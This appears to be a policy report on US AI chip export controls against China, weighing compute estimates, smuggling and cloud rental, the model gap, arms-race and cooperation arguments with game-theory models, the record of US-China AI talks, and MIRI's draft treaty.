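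Switching to Chinese chips is easier for running a finished model than for training a new one. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that Ascend and Cambricon chips could already handle many such tasks, whereas training needs thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. But training on Chinese chips is also possible. Brookings says the Chinese company Zhipu used only domestic chips for GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models.

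Most developers would still rather use Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that, for at least the next few years, they will prefer to train on Western chips whenever they can get them. Huang's figure of zero exaggerates how many have left, because it covers only Nvidia's direct sales. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia or buys smuggled ones still writes its programs for CUDA. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may therefore push more developers towards Huawei than the ban on sales did.

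Losing revenue in China has hardly hurt Nvidia so far. Its quarterly revenue roughly doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that. McGuire points out that American AI companies can't get enough chips. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it would have sold to China.

Influence is harder to measure. If China depended on Nvidia, Washington could threaten to cut off supplies, but it could not take back the chips already sold, and McGuire warns that a cutoff would take years to have its full effect. Rented chips give more leverage, because a cloud company can disconnect a customer at once. Mallaby doubted that this would work, since Chinese companies can rent under other names. Huang's wider fear is that other countries will adopt Chinese hardware too, though for now Huawei has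 few chips to spare for export.

### How much compute China has

The United States acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yam News reported in October 2026. China had about 10% of the compute but 18% of the chips. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records can't show where smugglers take the chips afterwards.

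Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, gave very different shares in September, 46% for the United States and 21% for China (reported in Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures were for computing capacity in general, so they probably include much that is of little use for advanced AI.

Satellite images also suggest that China's largest AI sites are small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data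 centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or exceed Huawei's.

China also gets AI chips through smuggling, though the number is highly uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

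Renting compute through the cloud probably matters more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely. Analysts at ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million, which would raise the compute available to China by at least 80%. If these lower figures are right, renting gave Chinese companies access to roughly as much compute as Huawei makes in a year.

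### How far behind Chinese models are

Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and have about seven times as much compute. Mallaby put the lead at only three to six months earlier in the year, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says "several months or more". Released models can suggest a smaller gap. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems, according to Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026). But rankings of public models exclude any stronger models that American companies have not released.

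If Amodei's guess about training efficiency is right, seven times as much compute should give the US a lead of about 17 months, far longer than the actual one. Adding 80% to China's compute to account for rented chips reduces the ratio to about four and the expected lead to about a year. Distillation may explain some of the remaining difference between the expected and actual leads. The calculation is crude, because national totals include many chips that run existing models instead of training new ones.

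DeepSeek is the case that both sides cite most often. Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek produced an impressive model in early 2025, despite more than two years of restrictions. McGuire was not surprised. He argues that a developer could still build a good model with relatively few chips then, and that the controls would hurt more as frontier training grew more expensive. He also thinks DeepSeek's true costs were far higher than it claimed, perhaps $500 million.

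DeepSeek's success shows that a skilled team can get close to the frontier with limited hardware, but it does not show that strict controls fail. The company trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule did not cover, and it could also rent better chips, as McGuire acknowledges.

DeepSeek's complaints about chips are equally ambiguous. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Alibaba's managers and Chinese officials have made similar statements, and McGuire reads them as proof that the controls work. The statements do suggest that Chinese models would be better with more chips. But American companies also complain of shortages, and some Chinese developers lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The failed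 R2 training run is better evidence that the controls work, because DeepSeek, a leading developer, lost time when it tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

The controls have probably slowed China, though nobody can say by how many months. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, Gregory Allen wrote that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts to smuggle chips and to build an alternative to Nvidia.

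### Does the case depend on when superintelligence arrives?

Even a modest delay could matter a great deal if it came at the right time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) will dominate for a century. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. If it was accelerating, they wanted controls as tight as the government could enforce.

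Brookings accepted that framing in February but drew the opposite conclusion. It agreed that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence was close and only American chips could produce it. But it thought that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models had become nearly interchangeable, so strict controls would deprive American companies of a large market and help Chinese chipmakers without securing a decisive advantage.

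Events in 2026 have made that premise outdated. The acceleration that alarmed Amodei removes the main reason Brookings gave for loosening the controls, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. By Brookings's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger than it was in February. The other condition in that reasoning is less secure, because Chinese developers with far less compute have stayed within months of the frontier.

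Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly a country puts AI to use in its economy and armed forces. McGuire replies that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, which he hopes the controls will eventually produce. The United States doesn't have a lead that long today, but even a short one could be decisive if AI improves so fast that a few months make a large difference in its abilities.

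How much weight Huang's warning deserves also depends on timing, because the harm he predicts depends on factories and software that will take years to mature. If the most dangerous period comes before 2030, Huawei will probably still be far behind and the controls will have provided most of their benefit. But a slowdown as long as the one Lifland wants could give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

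## The case that controls intensify an arms race and undercut cooperation

Even if the chip controls have slowed China, they could raise the overall risk from AI by making the two countries race harder or by making a war between them more likely. Both AI-safety researchers and China specialists have argued this. Most of them want Washington and Beijing to manage the danger together, and they think the controls make that harder.

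### How controls could make the rivalry worse

The controls may signal hostility to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, traces them to "compute governance", the idea of curbing dangerous AI by limiting access to chips. Researchers first had in mind anyone who might misuse AI, including terrorists, but American policymakers came to apply the idea almost entirely to China. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's plan for a slowdown in September 2026 shows how such a policy looks to China. As Stan reported, China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

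Controls may also lead each side to expect the other to race, which gives both a reason to race. The Cairo Review calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy and cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

The controls also give China more reason to build a separate supply chain. Huang objected to this mainly on commercial grounds. For people worried about an arms race, the problem is that Washington would lose a way to influence Chinese AI and perhaps a way to monitor it.

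The gravest possibility is that a large American lead tempts China to attack. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a country expecting its rival to leap ahead might prefer to fight now rather than later, when it would be weaker. The Cairo Review raises the possibility of cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centres, and of a Chinese move against Taiwan if Beijing believed that American companies were close to building artificial general intelligence with chips made there. The controls could add to this temptation because they already keep TSMC's best chips from China, so a war that stopped TSMC's factories would set American AI back much further than Chinese AI.

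Some supporters of chip restrictions also take the threat of sabotage seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any country close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, but that this threat could deter reckless attempts at dominance. There is little public evidence that AI has changed Beijing's plans for Taiwan, which it claimed long before AI chips existed. But a war over the island would be so destructive that even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh the benefit of extending the US lead in AI by several months.

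### When a truce is better than a lead

In a March 2025 article replying to Amodei, Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, may as well run. If both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race. Likewise, Goldstein and Salib argue, the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more each has to gain from a truce.

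One proposal is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and the tax revenue from its profits equally. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier so that both countries received the most powerful systems at the same time and neither had much to gain from a secret project.

The footrace analogy also gives the United States a selfish reason to keep the controls, because a runner with a big enough lead shouldn't stop. Goldstein and Salib accept that racing harder can make sense for the leader if each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it might be when AI speeds up its own development. Their warning about pre-emptive war is therefore a stronger objection to building a very large lead than the analogy is. A lead of several months is probably too short to be comparable to being half a mile from the finish in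 the analogy.

Babic and Wong (2026) use game theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Many supporters of controls seem to picture something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes for the United States in each game, with 4 as the best. China's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

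| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| The US races while China holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The US holds back while China races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether a country would rather win alone or have both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does, so trust doesn't help. Cooperation requires changing the payoffs, for example through inspections backed by penalties. In the stag hunt, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. Controls that convince Beijing that Washington will race could therefore destroy a truce that both sides want.

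Babic and Wong treat AI competition as a stag hunt because many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. That is true of medicine and most commerce, but not of military advantage, which one side can have only at the other's expense. A better argument for the stag hunt is that winning alone is worth very little if the winner is likely to build an AI that nobody can control.

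Which game applies therefore depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reasoning sounds more like that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A longer lead against greater enmity

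*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

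A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will accept defeat only if

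(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ / e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. A longer lead lets it be more careful, as Amodei argues, while greater enmity makes it less careful, as his critics argue. Controls could increase both:

| Invented example | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Highest safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
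| Without controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls that anger China a little | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Controls that anger China a lot | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |

In this version of the model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Only the enmity of the team that is behind matters, which here means China's fear of an American victory, because that fear determines what risks China will take to avoid one. If Beijing already saw an American victory as a catastrophe, controls could hardly increase its enmity, so the longer lead would reduce the risk.

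Nobody has measured Δ or e for the real competition, so the model can't settle the argument. It also leaves out war and sabotage, which a longer lead might make more likely. Export controls also don't change the gaps between American companies, which may matter more.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This finding may not apply to the openness that Goldstein and Salib recommend, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and the main purpose of openness between governments is to let them check that each is keeping its agreements.

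### AI talks before and after each tightening

The Cairo Review said that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime and would continue to do so. This claim can now be tested against events, because if it is true, AI diplomacy should have failed after Washington tightened the controls.

| Period | Change in the controls | US–China AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | No formal talks |
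| October–November 2023 | Tighter chip limits (17 October) | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (1 November); Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks (15 November) |
| May 2024 | No major change | Government talks on AI in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | Controls on memory and more equipment (2 December) | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (16 November) |
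| January–April 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; licence requirement for the H20 | No formal talks |
| July 2025–January 2026 | Permission to sell the H20, then the H200 | No formal talks |
| May–September 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi agree to new talks, then to a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule (16 November) | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen (19 November) |

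Progress on cooperation came within weeks of the 2023 tightening, and no formal talks took place while the US was loosening the rules in 2025. But the controls did take up some of the agenda at a meeting about AI risk in Geneva, where Chinese officials protested against them, and no second round followed.

China has retaliated mainly through trade. The day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars, missiles and chip-making machines. The announcement came ten days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. But not all of China's trade restrictions were responses to export controls. The Cairo Review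 counts its April 2025 limits on rare earths as retaliation for the controls, but China imposed them two days after Trump announced new tariffs.

China sometimes breaks off talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not publicly ended AI talks over chip export controls.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

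The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Six days after China's commerce ministry denounced Amodei's essay, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in New York (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, where he and Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

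Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The governments had promised another exchange in November but had not announced a date, and there seems to have been no report since that it took place.

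BIS issued the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meeting went ahead anyway. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the chip rule.

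The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether China considers itself committed to anything on military AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

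These events disprove the claim that controls make AI talks impossible. They don't prove that controls do no harm, because nobody knows what the two governments would have agreed to without the controls. Summit dates, tariffs and the change of president in Washington also affected when the governments talked. Beijing may be saving its response to the November rule for Miami. China gives up very little by agreeing to a dialogue and a hotline, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its most powerful models. If the controls have damaged trust, the damage would probably show only when one government asked the other for such limits.

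### Using the controls to bargain

Supporters of the controls reply that the race had already begun. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls therefore did not start the competition, but they could still have intensified it.

A better reply is that Washington can relax the controls in exchange for concessions, as it has already done twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that permission to sell the H20 was part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. That autumn, after negotiations in Kuala Lumpur, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year and China suspended its October restrictions on rare earths. Salib, who argued against racing in 2025, now favours this kind of bargaining.

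But both trades were for minerals, and neither brought any commitment on AI safety. An offer to sell chips may also be losing its value. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to develop its own chips. China's angry reaction to the remote-access rule suggests it cares more about the chips it can rent abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Washington has changed its policy so often that even its allies struggle to plan around it. Beijing has the same problem, because it has little reason to trust a promise to relax the controls if the next official can reverse it.

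### Counting chips and limiting both countries

Any agreement to slow AI needs a way to catch cheating, and inspectors could do this by counting chips. Goldstein and Salib compare AI with nuclear weapons and expect the most powerful AI systems to require industrial capacity that is hard to hide. As long as a few companies outside China make nearly all the best chips, inspectors could also use those companies' sales records to check how many of the chips each country has.

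If China made all its own chips, that check would disappear. Inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories, which they could do only with Beijing's permission. If the controls speed up China's move to its own chips, they slowly weaken one of the best tools for verifying a treaty. The controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to count. The problem is still small while Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

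The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. The threshold for the ban is about a third of the computation that DeepSeek's V3 required. Members would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. By comparison, the American remote-access rule applies only above about 758 H100s.

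MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient. Without such a ban, developers could soon use the permitted number of operations to train models that had previously taken several times as many. Export controls have this weakness because they limit China's chips without limiting its research on efficiency.

A treaty like this would deal with the critics' main complaint, because the United States would accept the limits it imposed on China. Neither country would need to be ahead to be careful. But Washington can impose export controls without Beijing's consent, while MIRI's plan requires both governments to stop work they consider vital and let inspectors into their data centres. MIRI admits that the political will for this does not yet exist. The treaty's members would also still need export controls against countries that refused to join.
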